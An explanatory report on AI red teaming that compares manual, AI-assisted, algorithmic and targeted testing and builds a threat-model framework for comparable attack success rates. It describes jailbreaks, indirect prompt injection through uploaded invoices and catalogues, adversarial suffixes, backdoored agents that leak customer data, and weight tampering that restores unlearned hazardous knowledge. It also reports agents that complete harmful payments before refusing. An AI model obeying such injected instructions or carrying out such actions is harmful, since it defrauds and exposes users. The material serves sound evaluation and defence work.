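# Combining manual, AI-assisted, algorithmic and targeted red teaming in one process with comparable metrics

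## The four kinds of red teaming and what each one reports

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find out how someone could make it misbehave. The term comes from military war games, in which "red teams" played the enemy against American "blue teams". Computer security later borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a network at its owner's request. AI red teaming is usually simpler. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, testers learn what a model is not supposed to do, then try one prompting strategy after another until it does it.

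Beyond that, red teaming is loosely defined. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that this wording does not specify which flaws to look for, who should look, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings. Under any definition, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack does not prove that the system has none.

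### A working vocabulary

Suppose a bank's website has a chat assistant that can look up a customer's account, read documents the customer uploads and start payments. The *target system* is everything an attacker of this assistant faces: the language model and its settings, filters and tools. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) in the configuration under test. The bank's assistant and the bare model underneath it are therefore two different target systems, and a weakness in one may be absent from the other.

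An *attack goal* is one forbidden outcome that an attacker tries to bring about, such as learning another customer's balance. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring public contest whose attack goals include stealing private data, destroying data and triggering payments that the user never intended. An *attempt* is a single attack together with the target system's response. A tester who asks for the balance outright, gets a refusal and asks again while posing as a bank auditor has made two attempts at one goal.

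The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure, by applying a written *success criterion*. The result depends on what the judge checks. If the assistant gives the fake auditor a made-up balance, the judge will record a successful attack if it checks only whether a figure appeared, but not if it compares the figure with the bank's records.

*Access level* means what the attacker can see or change. A customer sees only the assistant's replies. Someone with more access might also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, have a copy of its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or slip documents into its training data. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) call a system "closed-box" when attackers have only its external interface and "open-box" when they can reach its parameters.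 The US standards institute NIST (2025) also classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens.

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. A *jailbreak* gets a model to ignore its own safeguards, and the attacker is normally the user. For example, a bank customer might draw the bank's assistant into a role-play in which the bank's rules supposedly no longer apply. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker disguises instructions as ordinary input. The injection is *indirect* when the instructions are in outside material that the system reads while working for someone else, and in that case the user is the victim. For example, a stranger might send the customer an invoice with a line telling the assistant to pay a different account, which the customer then unsuspectingly uploads.

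The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as reached, but usage varies. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) divides the number of failed responses by the number of inputs, which gives a rate per attempt rather than per goal. The review adds that the rate may differ from one session to the next.

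### Four kinds, and how common they were

Red teaming used to produce mostly descriptions of weaknesses, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that it increasingly produces rates. How the attackers work largely determines whether an exercise produces a rate, and what kind. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues sorted the methods in 104 research papers into four groups: brute force, brute force plus AI, algorithmic search and targeted attack. In this report, they are manual, AI-assisted, algorithmic and targeted red teaming.

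In manual red teaming, people write the attacks and read the outputs. In AI-assisted red teaming, language models generate test cases or help find errors in the outputs, without a search that refines each attack. In algorithmic red teaming, a program repeatedly alters a given prompt, guided by feedback or at random, until the system fails or the budget runs out. Targeted red teaming focuses on one chosen part of a system, such as an interface, a poorly supported language or a step in training.

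The survey found 20 manual papers, 42 AI-assisted, 14 algorithmic and 28 targeted. These counts are now out of date, and even in 2024 they described published research rather than company practice. They also include work on defence, since at least two of the 14 algorithmic papers use random changes to a prompt or an image to detect jailbreaks. A newer review, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), covers 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. The two sets of counts don't show a trend, because the newer review puts AI-assisted and algorithmic work in a single automated class and leaves out attacks that manipulate a model's internals without written instructions. The older survey would have classed many of those attacks as targeted.

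### Manual red teaming: written findings, and sometimes a log

Manual red teaming requires a brief and people's time. Briefs vary widely. In 2022, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", suggesting a few topics but not defining harm. In a more recent study, security professionals were paid $2,000 for ten hours' work and told to proceed as in an ordinary penetration test, but to destroy nothing. Across the exercises in the 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Most testers worked through a chat window.

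Who the testers are affects what they find. For their earlier survey, Feffer and colleagues also examined six exercises from around 2022 and 2023. These tested DeepMind's Gopher, Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and various chatbots that visitors attacked at the hacker convention DEF CON. They found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowds, and language models that attacked themselves or one another.

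Crowd workers spent only about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and could reach the models only through an interface. Many kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. Experts had fewer limits on time and computing power, and sometimes got a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Two of the reports mention six or seven months of red teaming before release. The experts went deeper, but the risks they explored reflected who had picked them. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources.

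Whether a red team is internal or external also matters. Feffer and colleagues argue that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to make it happen. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and no developer decided against release. The public accounts rarely gave enough detail about the fixes to show whether the teams were timid or the problems were fixable.

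Manual red teaming usually produces written findings that describe what the tester did, what the system did, and why that is a problem. Some exercises also record every attempt. Anthropic released a dataset of 38,961 attacks from its crowdworkers, and contests generate even larger logs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A success rate can't be calculated from a consultant's report with a dozen findings, because nobody recorded the attempts that failed.

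### AI-assisted red teaming: a labelled set of prompts

Human attackers are expensive, and crowds tend to reuse templates, as Purpura and colleagues point out, so they produce many prompts but few new ideas. A language model can write thousands of test prompts in an afternoon, and it may need very little input. One early attacker model, already trained for the job, was given only the line "List of questions to ask someone: 1." and continued the list. A second model, usually a classifier trained on examples of offensive text, then labels the target system's replies.

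Such a test can run through an ordinary interface, but Feffer and colleagues found that teams who used language models in this way usually needed full access to the parameters, because they also retrained or fine-tuned the models. People spend less time writing attacks and more time choosing the classifier and checking its labels. The test produces a set of prompts, each with a reply and a label, and the share of prompts that caused a failure. That share leaves out failures the classifier can't detect. Feffer and colleagues give the example of classifiers trained on an existing collection of hostile chatbot conversations, which covers only certain kinds of offensive reply. Such a classifier would not flag a leaked address or dangerous code.

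People can stay involved when a model generates the attacks. In AART ("AI-Assisted Red Teaming"), they select the relevant ones. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gave human testers AI help at several steps. Their 71 participants probed shopping assistants both with and without this support. In the supported condition, one agent proposed attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report, while the person made the final decisions.

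Mean attack success rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual testers tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the model's flags and drafts with little change, and its proposals sometimes narrowed what they tried next. The model therefore partly chose what the human testers reported, so a reader of the 14.2% figure would want to know how often testers overruled the model.

### Algorithmic red teaming: a success rate within a budget

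The inputs here are a list of attack goals, a starting prompt for each, an automated judge, and a budget. Purpura and colleagues describe the loop that most recent methods share. An attacker model writes a prompt and sends it to the target system, an evaluator model grades the exchange, and the attacker model uses the grade to revise the prompt. The cycle then repeats.

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the grade is a number and the loop stops after at most 20 queries. A person still has to write the attacker model's instructions, which are more than 500 words long in PAIR. After that, the process mainly takes computing power.

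PAIR needs only the target system's replies. Other searches need the weights, because they calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the model's probability of complying. These searches often produce meaningless strings of characters, which filters for improbable text commonly catch, although a few of the prompts have also worked on closed-box systems.

In both cases the native output is the share of listed goals the program reached within a set number of queries. That rate means little without the query limit. The judge also has a different place than in manual work. People usually attack first and assess afterwards, whereas a program uses the assessment to steer the attack, a difference Feffer and colleagues call one of the sharpest contrasts in their 2026 review.

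### Targeted red teaming: proof that one part can break

A targeted test begins with a suspected weakness in a component, such as safety training that covered English well and other languages badly. GPT-4 had this weakness. Attackers got past its safeguards by writing in languages with few online texts, a type of attack absent from its safety training. Other examples in the 2024 survey include poisoned training data, attacks on the programming interface of a commercial model, and images with changes too small to see that make a model reply with a malicious link.

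The access needed for this kind varies by attack. The language attack needs a chat window and a translator, while one method of steering a model's internal activity needs both a safety-tuned and an untuned version of the model. The work depends mostly on specialist knowledge, and finding a flaw may take weeks even when demonstrating it takes a minute.

The result is a demonstration that an attacker with the stated access can break this component, and an engineer can act on it without any percentage. Researchers often attach a rate, but it measures how reliably the exploit works once someone has it, which has little to do with how easily an average attacker would get in. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks that depend on weights or fine-tuning access from their formal treatment of success rates, arguing that these need a different set-up.

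### Where the borders blur

The survey's own classifications show that the categories overlap. It reasonably lists PAIR under algorithmic search, but PAIR could equally be called AI-assisted, since language models write and grade every attack. It lists GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates jailbreak templates and keeps the ones that work, under brute force plus AI. It classifies the best-known search for adversarial suffixes, which uses a model's weights to build a string that defeats its refusals, as a targeted attack.

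Other writers categorize methods differently. Purpura and colleagues class PAIR as an automated attack and AART as a method with a human in the loop. Park and colleagues also divide methods by whether a person retains judgement, so they class a model that generates prompts entirely by itself as fully automated, though it is AI-assisted in the fourfold scheme. The meaning of "targeted" varies even more. In research on image classifiers, a targeted attack forces one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while in everyday security usage it means an attack on a chosen victim.

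Much of the trouble arises because the four categories sort tests by two different things. Manual, AI-assisted and algorithmic describe who or what produces and refines the attack, while targeted describes where it is aimed. The suffix search is therefore both algorithmic and targeted, and a person probing an assistant in Zulu is doing both manual and targeted red teaming. For measurement, it is more useful to record both facts about every test, and whether any feedback loop refined the attacks, than to settle on a label.

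### Four results that do not add up

In this example, the bank commissions one test of each kind in the same month. The figures are invented, but their form is typical.

| Kind | What the bank receives | Headline figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Twelve written findings, three of them severe | None | No record of failed attempts |
| AI-assisted | 5,000 prompts, 100 for each of 50 attack goals, with 150 replies labelled as failures | 3% | Prompts |
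| Algorithmic | Results for the same 50 goals, with at most 20 queries each | 80% | Attack goals |
| Targeted | One demonstration that a planted line in an uploaded document can redirect a payment | 1 of 1 | Components |

The average of 3%, 80% and 100% is 61%, which is not the rate of anything and leaves out the manual findings, including the severe ones. Ranking the tests doesn't work either, because the order can change with the unit counted, even though the assistant is the same. If the 150 failures in the AI-assisted test fall on 45 of the 50 goals, that test reached 90% of the goals, compared with 80% for the algorithmic test. But if the algorithmic program needed ten queries on average for each of the 40 goals it reached and used all 20 on each of the ten it missed, it succeeded in 6.7% of its 600 attempts, more than double the AI-assisted test's 3%.

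Besides using different units, the methods differ in threat model, effort, judging and coverage. A customer at a chat window has different powers from a stranger who can plant a document. Two weeks of skilled work, 100 prompts per goal and 20 queries per goal have no common measure. The testers judged their own results in one case, while a classifier or a grading model judged them in others. Neither program could find a failure outside the 50 listed goals, while the human testers were free to look beyond them.

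## Writing one threat model for all the methods

The bank's four tests gave incompatible numbers largely because each team was answering a different question, and no calculation can correct for that afterwards. The teams need to agree on the question before testing starts. Chouldechova and colleagues set out what such an agreement has to contain in a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

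### What a success rate estimates

In a hypothetical clinical trial, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. These percentages describe the people in the trial. A doctor wants to know about future patients, and for them the percentages are only estimates of the unknown three-year survival rates that the treatments would produce among all such patients. The true quantity that a measured rate estimates is called its *estimand*. Calling the new treatment "better" takes a further judgement, because side effects and cost may matter too.

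Attack success rates work the same way. If one jailbreak reaches 65% of its goals and another reaches 40%, the figures describe attacks that someone ran, but people usually use them to draw conclusions about future attacks.

Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. More patients survive two years than three on any treatment, so the new one could look better even if it did nothing. A larger trial would only make the difference more statistically significant. No reasonable medical study would do this, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies often make this kind of comparison, for instance between an attack success rate measured with one try per goal and another measured with several hundred.

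They argue that a comparison is sound if it has both *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the two estimands are worth comparing, and *measurement validity*, meaning that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. Confidence intervals don't establish either condition, because they describe only chance variation.

Neither condition requires identical procedures. To compare toxic speech in English and French from a system deployed in Canada, testers need one definition of toxic speech but different tests for the two languages. Conversely, running the same benchmark on two versions of a model gives a false comparison if the developers trained the newer version on the benchmark's questions. In a combined exercise, a person, a prompt generator and a search program will never work in the same way, but testers can use the same definition of what they are measuring for all three.

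### From "safety" to a number

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that reads email, looks up orders and can issue refunds. If the manager asks whether the agent is safe, "safe" could mean that it never pays out to fraudsters, never reveals a customer's address, or never insults anyone.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe three steps for getting from a vague concept like this to a percentage. *Systematisation* picks one meaning and defines it precisely. *Operationalisation* turns the definition into a test a team can run, with a list of prompts, a judge and a set of attacks. *Execution* is running the test to produce the percentage.

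Separating the steps lets a team see where a bad number came from. A team could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", measure it perfectly, and learn nothing about safety. More data won't fix that conceptual gap. If the definition is sensible but the judge misreads responses, the problem is measurement error, which a team can estimate and reduce. Many jailbreaking studies go straight from "safety" to prompts and judges, so readers can't tell which problem a study has.

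The product of the first step is a *probabilistic threat model*, written *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*).

- *s* is the success criterion. Given a request and the system's response, it returns 1 for a failure of the system and 0 otherwise. It stands for the verdict of an ideal expert, which the actual judge only approximates.
- *D* is the distribution of attack goals: which goals belong in the test, and how much weight each one has. In jailbreaking, a goal is usually a plain harmful request, before anyone disguises it. The prompts in the actual test are a sample from *D*, or ought to be.
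- *C* is the set of conditions the attacker works under, including access, information, resources and constraints.

For an attack that gets one try at each goal, the estimand is

α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(τ(*P*)), *P*) = 1 ], with *P* drawn from *D*.

Here *P* is the plain request, τ is the attack's rewriting of it, and *L* is the target system. α is the probability that the system fails on a goal picked at random from *D*. The criterion compares the response with the original request *P*, not the rewritten version, so an attack that garbles the request and gets a harmless answer does not count as a success.

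The target system is not part of *M*. With *M* fixed, a team can compare systems by changing only the system, or compare attacks by changing only the attack. If *M* changes too, a difference between two rates could come from *M* or from the system or attack that was changed.

### Criteria that look in the wrong place

Most jailbreaking studies treat any compliance with a harmful prompt as a failure and any refusal as safe, but an agent may refuse after it has already done the harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. Agents built with two popular toolkits, from OpenAI and Google, frequently carried out the harmful action and then refused the request. Someone who read only the final message would count that as a successful defence. The DTap judges check the simulated service itself,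 for example whether an unauthorised payment went through.

A written policy is a good source for *s*. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that use tools, and every attack in it aims at an action that the agent's own policy explicitly forbids. Harms such as stereotyping are harder to define, because people disagree about what counts and there is no payment record to check. A team can still write down the definition it chose, and without one nobody can measure how accurate its judge is.

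### Prompts that break no rule

The prompts in a test can also fail to represent *D*. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a large jailbreaking evaluation by Chu and colleagues. Chu and colleagues meant each prompt to violate one of 16 categories of AI companies' usage policies. They reported that attacks in the "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited such uses.

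Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with only one of them would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline, and complying with the other two would not have broken it.

Many of the ten prompts begin with "Can you" and ask whether the model can do something, so answering only "yes" would do no harm. One of the two harmless prompts asks for help producing large numbers of social media posts for a campaign. Meta's Llama 3 asked for more information and wrote no posts. The one clear violation asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. A model could therefore comply with most of the prompts in this category and still follow the policy.

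One group of researchers made these judgements on ten prompts, and another group might classify some of the seven differently. But several of the borderline cases depend on whether general advice to a campaigner counts as "facilitating" campaigning, and nobody had defined that word from the policy for the test. No one can decide whether a prompt belongs in the test until *s* settles questions like that.

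The original results also included a warning sign, because plain prompts with no attack succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. Either the models were extremely unsafe or the requests were mostly harmless. Sending every goal once in plain words is an easy check, and a high success rate is a reason to reread the list of goals.

A valid list of prompts for each risk does not make the risks comparable. The prompts about adult content and those about hate speech might differ in difficulty, in which case a higher failure rate for adult content does not show that the model is weaker there. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the comparison reasonable if both sets reflect the requests that users actually send, because it then shows which failure is more frequent in real use.

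The team also has to say whether its conclusion is about the listed goals or about a wider class that they represent. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 draws this distinction for ordinary benchmarks, separating accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. If an attack reaches 20 of the shop's 100 goals, its rate over all similar goals could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%, even if the 100 are a random sample. If someone picked the 100 because they looked interesting, no formula gives the rate for the wider class.

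### Conditions that reorder the models

The conditions in *C* can change which system looks safest. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report published by Cisco in May, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In single-turn tests, where the attacker sent one prompt and got one response, attack success rates ran from 2.19% to 64.91%. In multi-turn tests, where the attacker could adapt over a conversation, they ran from 7.89% to 88.30%. Seven of the 15 models show how much the ranking changed between the two kinds of test.

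| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted single prompts best, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which failed on a third of them, best resisted attacks spread over a conversation. Cisco calls Nova 2 Lite the cleanest inversion in the group. A buyer who had seen only the single-prompt results in May would have ruled out the model with the best conversation results. Newer models have since appeared, so the table is a poor guide to what to buy now.

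The results for the three Amazon models suggest that the extra turns don't explain the whole difference, because those models' rates fell by 26 to 35 percentage points in the multi-turn tests. Being allowed to continue a conversation can't make an attacker weaker, since the attacker can always stop after the first message, so something else must have changed too.

Conley and Chang tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and used a different set of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. They divided successes by prompts in the single-prompt tests and by attacks in the multi-turn tests. The goals and the unit of counting may therefore have changed along with the conditions. They also deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed, so neither column is an estimate of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

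The two Grok rows make a cleaner comparison because they cover the same model and the same tests, with only the reasoning mode switched on or off. Their multi-turn rates differ by almost 45 points. In the framework's terms, *M* stayed fixed while one setting of the target system changed.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues came closer to isolating a single condition. In one version of their benchmark, the user first asks the agent for help with a harmless, unrelated task, then attacks in the same conversation. This raised the rate of attack-induced failures by a further 17% on average across six models. A threat model for an agent should therefore say whether the attacker may make harmless requests before attacking.

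### Attacks on the weights and the training data

The formula for α shows why Chouldechova and colleagues set aside attacks that require a model's weights or access to fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). In the formula, a fixed system *L* receives a disguised request, but an attacker who alters the weights replaces *L* with a different system.

Fine-tuning also changes the unit of counting. One round may remove a model's refusals altogether, after which the attacker can reach all 100 goals with plain requests. This counts as one success, not 100, because every result depends on the same round of fine-tuning. To learn how reliably the attack works, the team would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

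When the attacker poisons training data, the success rate may be a share of tasks rather than of attacker goals. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) covers retail and airline agents with hidden backdoors. An attack succeeds when the agent sends sensitive data to a server the attacker controls, and the success rate is the share of tasks in which this happens. The attacker has a single goal, and the tasks are everyday jobs for the agent. A rate of 60% would mean that the agent leaks data in six in ten tasks, whereas in a prompt-based test it would mean that the attacker can reach six in ten of the listed goals.

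*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the results can differ. The researchers used eight "unlearning" methods to make a small Llama 3 model forget hazardous biology, then tried to bring the knowledge back, either with prompts or by tampering with the model's weights and internal activity. The original model answered 70% of a multiple-choice test on the subject correctly. After the unlearning method that scored best overall, it answered 26% correctly. The strongest prompt attack raised that to 28%, and the strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%.

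That model is well protected against customers at a chat window, but would be barely protected if its weights were published.

Tampering results may still help a team that is concerned only with prompt attacks. In 64 of 65 versions of the model, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. It also did at least as well in 60 of the 65 against separate prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which were unknown to most of the researchers. A fine-tuning result can serve as a cautious upper estimate of what prompts could achieve, though the exceptions show it isn't a guaranteed limit. All the versions came from one small Llama model, and larger models may behave differently. The estimate can also be far too high to be useful, as the gap between 28% and 66% suggests.

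### Why access levels should stay apart

The safest practice is to group results by what the attacker could do and report a separate rate for each group. NIST lists four such capabilities. An attacker with *query access* can send inputs to the system. An attacker with *resource control* can change documents or web pages the system will read. *Training data control* lets the attacker insert or alter training examples, and *model control* lets the attacker change the model's parameters. NIST classifies the attacker's knowledge separately.

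The distinction between knowledge and control matters for the shop. If its agent runs on a model whose weights are public, a fraudster can download them, but changing that copy doesn't affect the one the shop runs. The fraudster can, however, use the weights to find a string of text that defeats the model's refusals, and then email it to the shop. That attack combines full knowledge of the model with no more power to act than any other customer has. It needs its own group because a fraudster couldn't prepare it this way if the weights were secret.

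Pooling the groups can show a trend even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose that attackers who use only email reach 20% of the shop's goals, and attackers who can alter the model reach 90%. In spring the shop runs 100 tests of each kind and records 110 successes in 200, or 55%. In autumn it runs 100 email tests but only 20 of the more expensive model-altering tests. The agent is exactly as weak as before, but the pooled rate falls to 38 in 120, or 32%, so a manager who saw only the totals would think security had improved.

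Keeping the groups separate also shows which defence needs work. Chen and colleagues built separate test sets for direct attacks by the user and indirect attacks by a third party. Agents built with Google's toolkit were the most vulnerable to indirect attacks, at 55.7%. The agent framework OpenClaw, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was the most vulnerable to direct attacks, at 59.6%. A combined ranking would have hidden that these two systems need different fixes.

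Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, tested customer-service agents and also found that none was the safest under every threat model. Their software requires the tester to specify which component the attacker controls, which attack to use, and which event counts as success, such as the agent issuing a refund. In one demonstration, attacks by a malicious customer seeking an unauthorised refund succeeded 2.7% of the time, while attacks that used a malicious product catalogue to collect customers' details succeeded 39.1% of the time. These two rates should be reported on separate lines because both the attacker's access and the goal differed, and for the same reason the gap doesn't show that catalogues are inherently more dangerous than customers.

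### The refund agent's threat model

The shop can now replace the question "Is the agent safe?" with a threat model its testers can use. It first freezes the target system: the model version and the agent's instructions, tools, email filter and settings. All tests run on a copy of the shop with invented customers. The threat model has three parts.

- *Success criterion (s).* The attacker reaches a goal if the copied shop's records show the forbidden refund or order change that the goal names. For goals about private data, the agent's emails must contain the real entry from another customer's record. A promise of a refund does not count. A refund followed by an apology or a refusal does.
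- *Attack goals (D).* There are 100, and they count equally: 60 forbidden refunds, 25 disclosures of another customer's data and 15 unauthorised changes to an order. This split matches the fraud attempts that the shop recorded last year. Each goal names a particular order or customer, and the rule in the shop's policy that the agent would break.
- *Conditions (C).* The attacker can send emails from an ordinary address, read the agent's replies and see whether a refund arrives. The attacker has read the public returns page but not the agent's instructions. An attempt is one email thread with at most five messages from the attacker, who may open with a legitimate request. The attacker may practise on other models, but may not use the weights of the agent's own model. Every method has the same budget for each goal, and the shop restores its records after every attempt.

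Another shop could reasonably choose differently. This shop hides the policy from the attacking user, as Hashemi Rad and colleagues do, but a shop worried about dishonest employees would let the attacker read the agent's instructions. Last year's fraud is also an imperfect guide to *D*, because criminals may try things on an AI agent that they never tried on human staff. The shop has to make its choices before it sees any results and apply them to every team.

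The four methods can be held to this threat model to different degrees.

| Method | Does it fit? | What the shop must require |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Yes | Testers work through the 100 goals and log every attempt, including failures |
| AI-assisted | Yes | Each generated email belongs to one named goal |
| Algorithmic | Only if the search uses what a customer could see | No use of the agent's weights, its word probabilities or the shop's internal records |
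| Targeted | Only if the attack arrives as an ordinary customer's email | Other targeted attacks go into a separate group with its own conditions |

A fixed set of 100 goals discourages manual red teamers from looking beyond it. The shop can give them separate time to explore and report what they find in writing, without counting it in the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues also accept that some red teaming is meant to discover unknown problems, not to produce a measurement.

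AI-assisted red teaming has the opposite weakness, because a generator can easily write emails that fall outside the threat model. If it writes 5,000 emails and 2,000 of them ask for things the shop's policy allows, those 2,000 don't belong in the calculation. Ready-made software can have the same problem. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and concluded that a tool's design amounts to a built-in threat model, which may not match what the testers need. For example, a package that comes with prompts about hate speech might never test for forbidden refunds.

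In algorithmic red teaming, the attacking program's feedback should be limited to what a real attacker could observe. The program in DTap improves failed attacks using feedback from judges that can inspect the simulated services. In the shop's test, a program with that feedback might learn that the agent had drafted a refund and then cancelled it, which a fraudster would not know. The judge can still use the records to decide the final score, but during the search the program should receive only the agent's replies and whether the money arrived.

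Only some targeted red teaming fits the shared threat model. Testers who suspect that the agent is weaker in Welsh can pursue all 100 goals in Welsh, by email, and their results are comparable with everyone else's. If a stranger hides instructions in a document that an innocent customer forwards, the shop can keep *s*, but it needs a new *C* and probably a shorter list of goals, since some of the 100 make sense only for a dishonest customer. Attacks on the weights or training data need further groups, whose conditions also include how many examples the attacker may use or plant and how many times the testers repeat the whole attack.

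## Putting attempts and effort on a common scale

The shop's threat model gives every method the same budget for each goal but doesn't define the budget's unit. If a tester spends an hour on one careful email and a program sends 400 emails in the same hour, they have used equal time but made very different numbers of attempts. The shop must decide how many attempts an attacker gets and how to measure the effort behind them, because both choices change what a success rate estimates.

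### From one attempt to many

*ASR@1* is the share of attack goals that an attacker reaches with one attempt at each. *ASR@K* is the share reached at least once in *K* attempts at each. If the shop's testers make ten attempts at each of the 100 goals and reach 30 of them, ASR@10 is 30%, regardless of how many of the 1,000 attempts failed.

For a single goal, let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so

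Pr[at least one success in *K* attempts] = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

A goal with *p* = 0.01 will probably look safe in a test that tries it once, because 99 attempts in 100 fail. After 392 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that no attempt affects the next. That is roughly true when someone keeps sending the same prompt, in a fresh conversation each time, to a system whose replies vary at random. If the temperature is zero and the system repeats itself, a second attempt adds almost nothing. If the attacker learns from each refusal, as a search program does, *p* tends to rise and the formula gives too low a figure. A team has to measure ASR@K for such a program by running it for *K* attempts.

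### 392 responses against one

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-analysed. Huang and colleagues had tested two attacks on Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, generation exploitation, and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a suffix search that uses a model's weights.

The researchers ran GCG for 500 steps on each goal, then generated one response with the final suffix. Generation exploitation keeps the prompt fixed and varies settings such as the temperature. The researchers collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Generation exploitation's 0.89 is therefore close to an ASR@392, while GCG's 0.31 is an ASR@1. A goal with a 1% chance of success per try would almost certainly count as a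 success for generation exploitation and a failure for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps worked.

They also tested whether the settings themselves mattered, using 100 harmful prompts and 49 responses per prompt at each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 success rate rose with temperature. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost zero to slightly above it. A prompt whose success rate goes from 0% to 3% barely changes the single-response average, but it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

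Chouldechova and colleagues' second re-analysis covers the evaluation by Chu and colleagues in which most of the "political activities" prompts turned out to be borderline. That evaluation compared 17 jailbreak methods, given about 50 tries per prompt, with a baseline of plain prompts tried once each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 0.88 on that model, and many of the others were below 0.6.

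The two teams used different judges, so the exact size of the five-point gap means little. Many of the 160 prompts also ask for nothing harmful, which probably makes plain repetition look stronger than it would on goals that a policy forbids. Llama 2 is also long out of date. But none of these caveats makes it fair to compare a result from 50 tries with a result from one.

Anyone who reports the best of *K* attempts for an attack method should therefore also send the plain requests *K* times, and count the method as an improvement only if it clearly beats that result. The repeated requests should use settings that make the replies vary. Chouldechova and colleagues also mention a harder baseline, Best-of-N, which randomly alters the prompt on each try instead of resending it unchanged. Repeating the plain requests would take the shop little effort. It can send each of its 100 goals in plain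 words as many times as it tries the most persistent method.

### The same average, different goals

Suppose that 90 of the shop's goals have *p* = 0.001 and the other ten have *p* = 0.2. Then ASR@1 is (90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.2) / 100, or 2.1%.

With 100 attempts per goal, the attacker is practically certain to reach each of the ten weak goals and has a 1 − 0.999^100 chance, about 9.5%, of reaching each of the 90 strong ones. ASR@100 is therefore 18.6%. Putting the 2.1% average into the formula would give 88% instead.

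| Attempts per goal | Correct ASR | Extrapolated from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 19% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 100% |

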